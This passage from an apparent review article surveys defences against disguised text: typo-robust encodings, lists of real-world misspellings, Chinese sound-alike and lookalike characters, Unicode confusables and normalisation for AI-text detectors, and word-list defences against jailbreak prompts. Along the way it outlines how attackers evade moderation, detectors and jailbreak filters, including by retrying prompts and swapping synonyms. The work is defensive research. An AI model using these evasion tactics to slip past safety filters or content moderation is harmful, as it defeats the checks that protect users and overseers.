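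RobEn starts from a vocabulary of 100,000 common English words and links two words if the same string could be either one, spelled correctly or with a typo. It links "dumb" and "dub" because one could be a typo of the other, and "at" and "aunt" because "aut" could be a typo of either. It then sorts the linked words into groups and uses the most frequent word in each group as the code for that group. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of, or a special code for unknown strings if there is no such word.

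Two goals conflict in choosing the groups. **Stability** means that a word's typos lead to few different codes:

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|,

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and B(w) is the set of codes that w and its typos can receive. The best possible value is −1, when every word has a single code whatever the typo.

**Fidelity** means that the codes keep enough information for a model to do its task:

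Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here v(w) is a vector with a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over w's group, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is 0 when every word has its own code, and it falls sharply when two common words share one. Adding a rare word to a common word's group lowers fidelity only slightly, because a model that treats the code as the common word will nearly always be right.

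Jones and colleagues compare two ways of grouping words. One, connected components, puts two words in the same group if any chain of links joins them, which gives the highest stability. The same rule put "excellent" and "terrible" in one class when Jia and colleagues applied it to synonyms. It does less harm with typos because all the words in a group must have the same first and last letters, but it still gives "love" and "live" the same code.

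Agglomerative clustering starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two linked groups whose merger most improves

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab,

and stops when no merger helps. The team set γ to 0.3, which gave the best results on film-review development data.

### "At", "about" and "abet"

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "at", "about" and "abet", with invented frequencies of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. "Aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", and "abot" could be a typo of "about" or "abet". "At" and "about" share no typos, but "abet" connects them.

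| Groups | Codes that "abet" and its typos can receive | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | −1.00 | −0.495 | −0.849 |
| "At" alone, "about" with "abet" | 2 | −1.02 | −0.038 | −0.725 |
| Each word alone | 3 | −1.04 | 0 | −0.728 |

Clustering by connected components produces the first row. No typo can change a word's code, but the model receives "at" and "about" as the same word. Agglomerative clustering produces the second row. It keeps the two common words apart, and only the rare word "abet" has typos with different codes. "Aet" gets the code for "at", and "abot" gets the code for "about".

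Because there are few codes, a program can run the classifier on every possible encoding of a sentence. If a sentence contains "abet" once and no other ambiguous word, it has two possible encodings, however many typos the attacker tries. If the classifier labels both correctly, no permitted typo can change the answer. A sentence with three such words would have at most eight encodings.

Most real sentences have few possible encodings. With agglomerative groups, 66% of the film-review sentences had only one, as did 25% of the examples in RTE, the inference task with the lowest share. In both tasks, most examples had fewer than nine. Only 0.009% of all examples had more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted those as failures without checking them. Their certified accuracy is therefore almost exact, unlike certified accuracy computed from interval bounds.

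### What the guarantee costs

The next table gives averages over six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English-language tests that includes sentiment, paraphrase and inference. The word recogniser in the table is the 2019 version with the neutral word.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT with word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
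| BERT with connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with agglomerative groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

RobEn's certified accuracy is 36 points higher than the recogniser's accuracy under attack. The true gap is probably larger, because the attack tried only a few typos per word. The recogniser did much better in its own paper, where the attacker could change only one or two letters in a sentence.

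The defence loses ten points on clean text compared with plain BERT, although the recogniser also loses eight. The loss varies by task. Agglomerative groups lowered clean accuracy by about four points on the paraphrase test MRPC, but by more than 15 on the inference dataset MultiNLI. On RTE, which has two possible answers, certified accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing.

Scrambled letters are much easier to defend against. If the attacker can only rearrange a word's inner letters, RobEn can build the code from the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order and the last letter, so no rearrangement changes the code. Plain BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under this attack, while BERT with RobEn scored 81.4% with or without the attack.

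The guarantee covers only the permitted edits, which exclude changing a word's first letter or making two edits in one word. People who want to disguise a word do both.

### ANTHRO and CrypText: variants from real posts

People write "dirrrty", "de-pres-sion" and "democRATs", which random typos would rarely produce. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a tool called ANTHRO to collect such spellings from real posts. They searched 18 million texts, mostly from collections of abusive or sensitive material, including Wikipedia and Reddit comments, tweets and search queries.

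ANTHRO gives each word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first two letters, drops later vowels and replaces similar consonants with the same digit. It also treats characters such as "@" and "a" alike, so "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263. To find variants of a word, ANTHRO takes the strings with the same code and keeps those within a small edit distance. The full list has more than 600,000 variants.

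Le and colleagues first used the list for an attack, ANTHRO. They compared it with TextBugger, which generates its own typos, on BERT and RoBERTa models that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. Adding the spelling corrector NeuSpell to simpler clean-up steps lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 points, to 66.3%, but lowered ANTHRO's by only 7.5 points, to 73.7%. Correctors like NeuSpell learn from common or artificial misspellings, and a writer can make a new variant by repeating a letter once more.

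The same kind of list can also help defend a model. The team collected variants from a separate set of 34 million news comments and added them to BERT's training texts. They also trained a CNN that receives only the sound codes. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on toxic comments, so lower is better.

| Model | ANTHRO attack | ANTHRO and TextBugger combined |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72% | 82% |
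| BERT trained on collected variants | 41% | 72% |
| CNN with sound codes only | 14% | 86% |

Both defences worked well against variants that keep a word's sound, but did poorly once the attacker could also use TextBugger's typos, many of which change the sound. As with synonyms, much of the protection depended on the attacker choosing from a list similar to the defence's.

Coverage also varies between sites. The team used ANTHRO to generate variants of about 3,000 offensive words and found 55.7% of them in the news comments, so a moderator who relied on those comments alone would have missed almost half.

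Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, turned the approach into a searchable database with over 2 million strings and more than 400,000 sound codes. To normalise a text, CrypText takes each string and looks up ordinary words with the same sound code and a similar spelling. A language model then picks the one that best fits the sentence. The paper doesn't report how often the result is correct.

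Normalising can also remove meaning. In a search of tweets from November 2021, 67% of those containing "democrats" were negative, but the share was 87% when the search included variants of the word. A system that changes "democRATs" to "democrats" deletes the insult, so it would be better to keep the original spelling as a second input. Le, Ye and colleagues suggest using the presence of a variant as a warning sign.

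CrypText's designers expected its list to become outdated, so a crawler regularly adds new spellings from recent tweets. The database stays current only while the crawler can access new posts. Neither paper tests an old list on newer posts, which would show how quickly a list becomes less effective.

### Chinese characters that look or sound alike

Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, about 3,500 of them in common use, and many look or sound alike. A writer can change 赌博 (gambling) to 堵搏, which looks similar, or 色情 (pornography) to 涩情, which sounds the same. The writer can also split a character into its parts, insert a symbol or spell the word in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Chinese also has no spaces between words, which makes it harder for a spelling corrector to find the word that needs fixing.

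*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) combines a corrector with a classifier that uses the look and sound of each Chinese character. The corrector is a translation network trained on 2 million pairs of disguised and original sentences for each task. The classifier then receives three vectors per character: one for its meaning, one computed from a small picture of it and one for its pinyin. A disguise that the corrector misses may still look or sound like the original.

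The team tested TextShield on 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts that real users had disguised. For posts with at most one disguised word, TextShield raised a CNN's accuracy from 48.8% to 92.2% on abuse and from 49.6% to 94.4% on pornography. The spelling corrector Pycorrector added less than one percentage point in either case. TextShield lowered accuracy on undisguised text by at most one percentage point.

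It also held up fairly well in an adaptive attack, where a Chinese version of TextBugger could query the whole system. The attack succeeded on 21.9% of abusive and normal texts, compared with 86.0% for the undefended CNN and 83.0% with Pycorrector. However, the attack used the same six kinds of disguise as the corrector's training pairs, so a new kind might succeed more often. The corrector fixed fewer than 30% of the sound-alike characters in real posts, and misspelled pinyin remained a weak point of the whole system.

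Several of the same researchers then replaced the corrector with AdvGraph, a graph of character relations (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021, *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*). The graph links two characters if their pinyin is the same or differs by one dropped letter. It also links each character to the ten that look most like it, according to a network trained on 10,000 hand-labelled comparisons. A standard algorithm turns the graph into a vector for each character, which the classifier uses alongside the character's meaning vector.

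The vectors also capture indirect relations. Spammers often write 崴 for 微, the first character of the Chinese name for WeChat. The graph doesn't link the two directly, but they share neighbours, so their vectors can still be close together.

On 1,000 disguised spam adverts, the graph raised a CNN's accuracy from 63.0% to 91.6%, while a spelling corrector raised it to 75.8%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.8%. The graph also cut attackers' success rate against a Bi-LSTM from about 76% to about 40%, even when they could query the whole system. The spelling corrector cut it by only two to four points, because attackers could fool the corrector too.

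Li and colleagues argue that fixed defences usually handle only known variants, while spammers keep changing the variants they use. A graph of relations between characters should go out of date more slowly than a list of spellings, since the look and sound of characters hardly change, but its coverage still matters. *RoChBert* (2022) notes that AdvGraph covered only 3,000 common characters, and introduces a larger graph with 7,707 characters and 109,706 links.

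### Disguised insults and large language models

These classifiers are small by current standards, and a large language model might recognise the disguises without a list. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine large language models on about 20,000 toxic Chinese texts with eight kinds of disguise. Native speakers rated samples of the disguised texts as fairly readable, with an average score of 3.94 out of 5. The table shows the share of toxic texts that four of the models detected when given instructions in Chinese.

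| Model | No disguise | Average of eight disguises | Sound-alike characters | First letters of pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 70.1% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 72.6% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 59.5% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 85.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures describe early 2025, but the pattern is still informative. Traditional characters, which are common in ordinary text, hardly lowered detection. Sound-alikes lowered it the most, and they were also hard for TextShield's corrector.

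Yang and colleagues then gave two models a few examples of each disguise, in effect a very short variant list. With ten examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's detection of pinyin initials rose from 41.7% to 86.4%, while its false alarms on harmless text rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on ten examples raised its detection of split characters from 59% to 98%, but it also raised false alarms from 3% to 31% of harmless texts, including a message written with emoji that admired somebody's daily five-kilometre run.

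According to the paper's abstract, both methods cause excessive false alarms, but its figures support this only for fine-tuning. With both methods, the models often misinterpreted the disguised words, with error rates from 30% to 74% depending on the model and the disguise. In one case, GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged an insult but took the split character for "monkey" to mean "dog".

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, use outside lists to recover the original word. Their method, C²TU, has a graph of characters that sound alike and a lexicon of toxic words. The graph ignores tones and allows for regional accents, such as confusing "n" with "l". C²TU works as follows:

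1. Compare every stretch of the text with the lexicon, and keep each match in which all the characters sound alike.
2. For each match, use a language model to compare the likelihood of the sentence as written with its likelihood after restoring the toxic word.
3. Make the replacement that raises the likelihood most, then recalculate the rest. Stop when no replacement helps.

The second step is essential because the lists alone produce many false matches. For example, 干净 (clean) sounds close enough to 杠精 (troll) to match it. The language model should reject that replacement in a sentence about a clean room.

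C²TU beat the best competing method by up to 71% in F1 score and 35% in accuracy. The competitors included prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while C²TU used only BERT or a 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that lists can help restore disguised words, but it doesn't show how much lists would improve a large model's detection of toxic texts, which Yang and colleagues tested.

Ma and colleagues also had to clean their lexicons by hand, because disguises can become ordinary words. 辣鸡 (spicy chicken) began as a sound-alike for 垃圾 (rubbish), and on social media it may now be more common than the original insult. They removed such forms and kept only the original words, since the graph can still match the sound-alikes. The lexicon therefore needs new entries for new insults but not for new sound-alikes of existing ones. The graph has no links for emoji, split characters or pinyin initials,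 so those disguises would need a separate resource.

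## Lookalike and invisible characters: the Unicode confusables table

Lists of disguised spellings go out of date because people keep inventing new spellings. But lookalike and invisible characters all have to come from Unicode, a published list, so a defender can in principle check every character on it in advance.

### Code points and normal forms

Unicode gives each character a number, its code point, written in base 16 after "U+". Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. Version 18.0 contains 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's release announcement (2026).

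Some characters also have more than one encoding. Å can be a single code point, or an A followed by a separate code point for the ring above it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look the same, like the two versions of Å. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as an ordinary T and the Gothic 𝔗 used in mathematics.

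Unicode has four normal forms. NFD splits characters into their parts using canonical equivalence, and NFC does the same and then recombines the parts. NFKD and NFKC work the same way but also replace compatibility variants with their plain versions. The first two examples below come from *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a tool for checking automatic transcriptions.

| Character | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
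|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å (U+00C5) | A + ring | Å | A + ring | Å |
| Gothic 𝔗 (U+1D517) | 𝔗 | 𝔗 | T | T |
| Fullwidth Ａ (U+FF21) | Ａ | Ａ | A | A |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | а | а | а | а |

Fullwidth Ａ is a wide version of the Latin letter for East Asian typesetting, so compatibility normalisation turns it into a plain A. Cyrillic а belongs to a different alphabet and only looks like Latin a, so all four normalisation forms leave it unchanged. A program needs a separate lookup table to connect the two.

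### How the confusables table works

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Technical Standard 39, 2025) provides a table of lookalike characters in a file named confusables.txt. Each line maps a character to a prototype, for example Cyrillic с (U+0441) to Latin c (U+0063). The file maps about 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

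To compare two strings, a program turns each one into a "skeleton":

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, if it has one.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. "Pаypаl" with two Cyrillic а's has the same skeleton as "Paypal" in Latin letters. "Scope" and "ѕсоре" are also confusable when both are lowercase, although the second is entirely Cyrillic. If a string contains right-to-left letters, the program puts the characters in the order they appear on screen before computing the skeleton.

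The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing strings such as domain names and user names, and warns that they are not for display. One reason is that the table maps the digit 1 to the letter l, so "11 May" would become "ll May". A program that rewrites text for a language model therefore needs to use only selected mappings from the table. Moe and Roald point to a second Unicode file, intentional.txt, which lists characters that typefaces often draw identically.

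The table also follows chains of lookalikes. Coptic ⲥ looks like a Greek form of sigma, ϲ, which looks like Latin c, so all three get the same prototype. The Unicode Consortium accepts that this will sometimes match strings that don't look very similar, because measuring degrees of similarity would take more data and computing. Chains of synonyms caused much more damage when they put "excellent" and "terrible" in one class.

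The table can also conflict with compatibility normalisation (NFKC). The long s (ſ) in old books looks like an f, so the table maps it to f, but NFKC turns it into an s. In a post, paultendo reports 31 characters on which the two disagree, so the result can depend on which one a program applies first.

### What a lookalike does to the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "terrible" is often a single token. If an attacker replaces the first e with Cyrillic е, the vocabulary has no entry for the mixed string, so the tokeniser builds it from smaller pieces, perhaps "t", "е", "rr" and "ible". A zero-width space in the middle of the word also splits it into smaller pieces.

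*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that lookalikes multiplied the number of tokens in a text by 3.40 for BERT, 4.00 for RoBERTa and 4.12 for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. None of the three tokenisers produced an "unknown" token, so the model still receives the whole text, but in fragments it has rarely seen together.

Software that only counts words has similar trouble. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) tested three language research programs on a version of "No matter what, love is love!" with emoji and lookalike characters. A person would count eight items, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13.

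### The five steps in DeBERTa-ConPara

DeBERTa-ConPara is a detector that classifies a text as written by a person or by AI. Its attacker has an AI-written text and wants the detector to label it human. Mady and colleagues trained it on about 1.55 million English texts, half of them written by people. Before a text reaches the tokeniser, a program can clean it up in five steps:

1. **Lookalikes.** Replace Cyrillic, Greek, fullwidth and stylised letters with the Latin letters they resemble, using a hand-picked confusables table.
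2. **Typography.** Replace curly quotation marks, long dashes and fraction symbols with plain keyboard characters.
3. **Accents and variants.** Convert the text to NFKD, delete the marks that combine with letters, and convert it to NFC. This turns é into e.
4. **Invisible characters.** Delete everything Unicode classes as a format character, including zero-width spaces, joiners, direction marks and soft hyphens.
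5. **Spaces.** Reduce each run of spaces to one.

The steps involve no machine learning and take very little time. The same input always gives the same output, and a second pass changes nothing.

### Cleaning the training texts, the test texts or both

Mady and colleagues tested the detector on RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eight kinds of text, including recipes and poetry, and AI writing from eleven models. Its test set has 672,000 texts, and its organisers keep the labels secret. One category of texts is unaltered, and each of the other eleven is altered by a different attack.

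The experiment tested all eight combinations of three choices: whether to normalise the training texts, whether to normalise the test texts, and whether to give the model 30 extra measurements, such as sentence length and amount of punctuation. The extra measurements lowered the overall detection rate regardless of which texts were normalised. When both sets were normalised, the measurements cut detection of AI-written poetry from 87.9% to 38.1%, perhaps because poems have unusual sentences and punctuation.

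The next table shows the four combinations without the extra measurements. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts flagged at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts.

| Training texts | Test texts | All categories | Unaltered | Lookalikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% | 95.44% | 95.44% | 95.44% |
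| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% | 96.98% | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The best overall result came from training on raw texts and normalising only when the detector was in use. For the detector trained on raw texts, normalising the test texts raised detection to 96.98%, from 85.78% for lookalikes and 73.80% for zero-width spaces. For the one trained on normalised texts, the gain was 84 points for lookalikes and 94 for zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues describe the gain as a rise to 96.98% from 11.05% for lookalikes and 1.12% for zero-width spaces, but those figures compare the first row with the last, which also differ in training texts.

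In the normalised rows, detection is the same for altered and unaltered texts because the five steps restore the original text exactly. This is also why normalising the training data does harm. RAID's training set contains many altered copies of each text, and normalisation turns some of them back into the original, so the program that removes duplicates deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore never trained on the lookalikes, zero-width spaces or extra spaces that it could have learned to ignore.

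The effect of normalising the training data therefore can't be separated from the effect of having about a third fewer RAID texts. Mady and colleagues also trained each model only once for this experiment, and when they trained another version three times with different random seeds, its overall detection rate varied by 10.68 points. The small difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance, but chance can't explain a rise from 1% to 95%.

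Normalising the test texts helped substantially with only two of the twelve categories, lookalikes and zero-width spaces. For the detector trained on raw texts, it slightly lowered detection in nine of the others, by 0.09 to 0.24 points. Normalising also raised the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector that isn't trained on labelled examples and uses a different tokeniser, from 0.683 to 0.873 for lookalikes and from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces. It hardly changed the AUC for the other ten categories. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one model.

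The experiment didn't include an adaptive attacker. RAID's attacks predate this pipeline, but an attacker who reads the pipeline's published code could look for a lookalike character missing from its hand-picked table.

### A second detector, and questions for chat models

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text by replacing a share of the letters in each text with lookalikes. With 5% replaced, about 15 letters per text, 13% of the AI-written texts escaped detection. With 20% replaced, 41% escaped, and replacing more made no difference.

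They then tried two defences against the 20% version. NFKC had no effect, just as it left Cyrillic а unchanged in the worked example above, and 41% still escaped. A lookup table of common confusables cut this to 2%.

Repairing the characters with the table did not fix the detector's other faults. At its standard threshold, the detector labelled 76.3% of abstracts written by human researchers as AI-written. The main experiments use only this detector and only English texts.

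Large chat models are better at reading text that contains lookalikes. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. They used a textbook exercise to prove or disprove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. Popular models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, still answered it when lookalikes replaced nearly every character and people found it hard to read.

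Memory may explain much of this. When Alexander and colleagues deleted the word "rational" from "nonzero rational number", the models put it back without comment. The researchers therefore reworded the question to ask about the product of 7x and y, and replaced the 7 with a lookalike that the models didn't recognise when asked. ChatGPT then proved the result for xy instead of 7xy.

This failure is mild, since the statement is true with or without the 7 and the proof is almost the same. But it shows that a model can silently drop a character it can't read and answer a more familiar question. A missing digit would matter far more in a dosage or a price. A lookup table could restore the 7 before the model reads the question, if the table includes the character the attacker chose.

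### Damage to other languages, numbers and emoji

Normalising the input has almost no effect on detection in English texts without character attacks. Mady and colleagues compared raw and normalised input on two other English benchmarks, and the detection rates agreed to four decimal places. The five steps would clearly damage text in some other scripts, though Mady and colleagues describe the effect on other scripts as an open question.

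Step 3 removes accents, which changes Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). It also deletes some Hindi vowel signs, so "में" (in) becomes the single letter "म".

Step 1 also rewrites genuine Cyrillic and Greek text. If the table maps Cyrillic с, о and р to Latin c, o and p, the Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes the English word "cop", and "рост" (growth) becomes "pocт", with three Latin letters and one Cyrillic. These changes would break the Russian words into unfamiliar tokens, as the attacker's substitutions do to English words.

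Deleting invisible characters in step 4 can change meaning too. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the non-joiner, and the name "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to look right. Many emoji also need joiners. Di Cristofaro shows that the face with spiral eyes consists of a face, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

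Compatibility normalisation also changes numbers, turning 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

A more selective program could avoid much of this damage. Technical Standard 39 includes a test for strings that mix scripts. A program could apply it to each word and rewrite only the mixed ones, which would repair "pаypаl" and leave "сор" and "рост" alone. It would miss "ѕсоре", where every letter is Cyrillic. For such words, the standard suggests checking the context. A Cyrillic lookalike of "circle" is normal in a web address ending in the Cyrillic .рф but suspicious before .com. A text filter could similarly rewrite a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence. The standard also describes where joiners are legitimate, so a program could keep them there and delete them between Latin letters. Neither of the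 two detector studies tested such rules.

Variation selectors are invisible characters that determine which version of a character appears on screen, such as the black-and-white or the colour version of a heart. With version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium began recommending that software make invalid uses of them visible, because research has shown that attackers can use sequences of them against AI applications. Unicode classes them as combining marks, so a filter that deletes only format characters misses them. DeBERTa-ConPara's third step removes them along with the accents.

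### Why a character table covers more than a synonym list

Cyrillic а looks like Latin a in every word, so one entry in the confusables table covers all of them, including names, slang, program code and words that nobody has used before. A synonym list covers only the words it contains, and whether two of them are synonyms depends on the sentence, as with "urge" and "recommend".

Unicode also has a limited number of characters. The 6,565 entries that paultendo counted cover about 4% of them, and people can check the rest for lookalikes. An attacker who uses only listed characters gains nothing, because the model receives the same input for the altered text as for the original, however many letters change. The Synonym Encoding Method gives the same guarantee for words that share a code, but it has to put some synonyms in different groups. A system that handles only English rarely has to separate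 lookalikes in this way.

The confusables table changes between Unicode versions, so a defence that stores skeletons has to recompute them after each update. In May, the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data for version 18.0. That version added 13,007 characters, although 11,328 of them belong to the ancient Chinese Seal script and are unlikely to pass for Latin letters. The normal forms, by contrast, are guaranteed to stay stable, and the draft release notes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) list no significant changes to them.

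Resemblance is also a matter of degree and depends on the font. A reader may accept a letter that looks only roughly right, especially in a familiar word, and no fixed table can include every such case. Disguises made from ordinary keyboard characters are another gap. Mady and colleagues say their pipeline at least partly repairs disguises such as "Th1s", but none of the five steps they describe changes an ordinary digit. Chinese characters that look or sound alike need separate resources, such as the character graphs described in the previous section.

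A character table also can't undo a change of wording. When trained on raw texts and tested on normalised ones, DeBERTa-ConPara detected 96.98% of the AI-written texts with lookalikes but only 89.61% of the paraphrased ones.

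## Word lists applied to prompts for large language models

A chat model receives an open-ended prompt, which may contain a question, a program or a pasted email, and writes a free-form answer rather than choosing from a short list of labels. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. A table of lookalike characters can still repair disguised letters in such a prompt, whatever the words are, but word lists are harder to use.

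### Two word lists against stored prompts

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested two word-list defences against jailbreaks. Their benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud and disinformation, and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. It also stores prompts that earlier attack methods produced for the harmful requests. They used four sets of these prompts (PAIR, GCG, JB-Chat and Prompt with RS) and four models from 2023 and early 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. A separate model, Llama-3-70B, judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request.

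One defence swaps each word of the prompt for a synonym with a probability of 5%. A 100-word prompt gets five replacements on average, and the chance that it gets none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The other defence deletes every word missing from the English dictionary in wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies. Neither defence requires training or access to the model's internals.

The table shows how often the stored prompts got a harmful answer, so lower is better.

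| Stored prompts | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| PAIR | Synonym substitution | 22% | 0% | 21% | 24% |
| PAIR | Dictionary removal | 61% | 1% | 18% | 25% |
| GCG | None | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| GCG | Synonym substitution | 11% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| GCG | Dictionary removal | 18% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| JB-Chat | None | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
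| JB-Chat | Synonym substitution | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JB-Chat | Dictionary removal | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with RS | None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Prompt with RS | Synonym substitution | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Prompt with RS | Dictionary removal | 91% | 0% | 11% | 46% |

Synonym substitution, which Chao and colleagues call "surprisingly effective", held every set of attack prompts to a success rate of 24% or less. Removing words that aren't in a dictionary worked well against GCG but barely protected Vicuna from JB-Chat and Prompt with RS, which still succeeded 89% and 91% of the time.

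A third defence in the same benchmark, a perplexity filter, suggests why. It rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%, but left PAIR at 69% and JB-Chat at 90%. The GCG prompts evidently contain strings that people wouldn't normally write, while the other two sets read like ordinary English, which a dictionary filter would generally leave intact.

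The results for the GPT models probably overstate how well every defence works. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success on these models fell to about 5% after the prompts became public, probably because of safety patches. PAIR seems to have become less effective too. Its success on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter, which had no effect on PAIR for Vicuna. Synonym substitution reduced PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 to 21%, but the substitution itself may have contributed little to that drop.

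Vicuna and Llama-2 have published weights that don't change, so they give a fairer comparison. On Vicuna, synonym substitution cut attack success rates from 69–90% to 2–22%. On Llama-2, it cut the success rate of the only set of prompts that had worked from 90% to 0%. These effects are large for such a crude defence, probably because many stored prompts work only with their exact wording.

By contrast, GCG's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 4% without a defence to 15% with synonym substitution. With 100 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. Some swaps may have made a request look less harmful to GPT-4. Others may have changed the request so much that GPT-4 gave a harmless answer, which the judge wrongly counted as a successful attack.

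### Retries and damaged requests

All the stored prompts came from attacks on undefended models, so nobody had adapted them to the word lists. Chao and colleagues point out that reusing prompts gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The 24% in the worst of these cases is therefore a minimum.

Random substitution also gives attackers a new chance each time they resubmit a prompt. A 20-word prompt has a 36% chance of staying unaltered, so an attacker who submits it five times has an 89% chance that the model receives the original wording at least once. For a 100-word prompt, the attacker needs about 117 attempts for a 50% chance. A fixed table like the one in the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) doesn't have this weakness, because it makes the same changes every time.

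A defence can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the text, and one that turned every prompt into nonsense would get a perfect score. The judge checks whether the answer fulfils the original harmful request, so if a swap turns the request into a different question, the attack counts as a failure even if the model answered the new question in full.

This makes it essential to measure the effect on harmless requests, which the benchmark did only in part. Chao and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama-2 on the 100 harmless requests and report that the defences didn't raise the refusal rate substantially. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 9% and Llama-2 more than 60%. Llama-2's low rates in the table above are therefore partly due to its refusing most requests on these topics, harmful or not.

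A model can confidently answer a question whose meaning a synonym has changed, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are good. Chao and colleagues describe their refusal test as a simple sanity check and also recommend standard tests of answer quality. Without such results, it is unclear how much the 5% substitution reduces the model's usefulness.

### When the attacker swaps the synonyms

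*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a different defence, which compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and also screens it with a component called InputAgent. To get past the store, the attacker took 1,440 jailbreak prompts for the model ChatGLM3-6B and had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled any stored jailbreak.

Of the altered prompts, 48 (3.3%) got past InputAgent and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer, compared with 6.9% and 4.9% of the original prompts. The paper suggests that the swaps weakened the features that made the prompts work. This fits the result for synonym substitution in the 2024 benchmark, where the defender made the swaps.

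But the attacker in this test stopped as soon as a prompt looked unfamiliar, without checking whether it still worked on the target model. An attacker who tested every version against the whole system and kept only those that succeeded would probably do better. Such an attacker could use the same approach against random synonym substitution by searching for prompts that still work after many different sets of swaps.

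### Open vocabulary

The certificates in earlier sections cover a finite set of changes to a given text. Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak attacker's task much more broadly. The attacker looks for any prompt P in T* such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where G is the harmful goal and T* is the set of all token sequences of any length. P doesn't have to stay close to some original text.

A large language model has an open vocabulary, meaning that it accepts any string. Its tokeniser breaks unfamiliar strings into known pieces, called tokens, down to single characters or bytes if necessary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, so no word list can cover more than a tiny part of them.

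The defender then has to decide what to do with strings outside the list. Leaving them in lets an attacker use them. Deleting them, as dictionary removal does, also deletes new names, technical terms and parts of computer programs, and with an English dictionary it would delete nearly all of a prompt in Hindi.

A classifier of film reviews can lose many of these strings without much harm, but a prompt often depends on every word.

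### One synonym in a coding request

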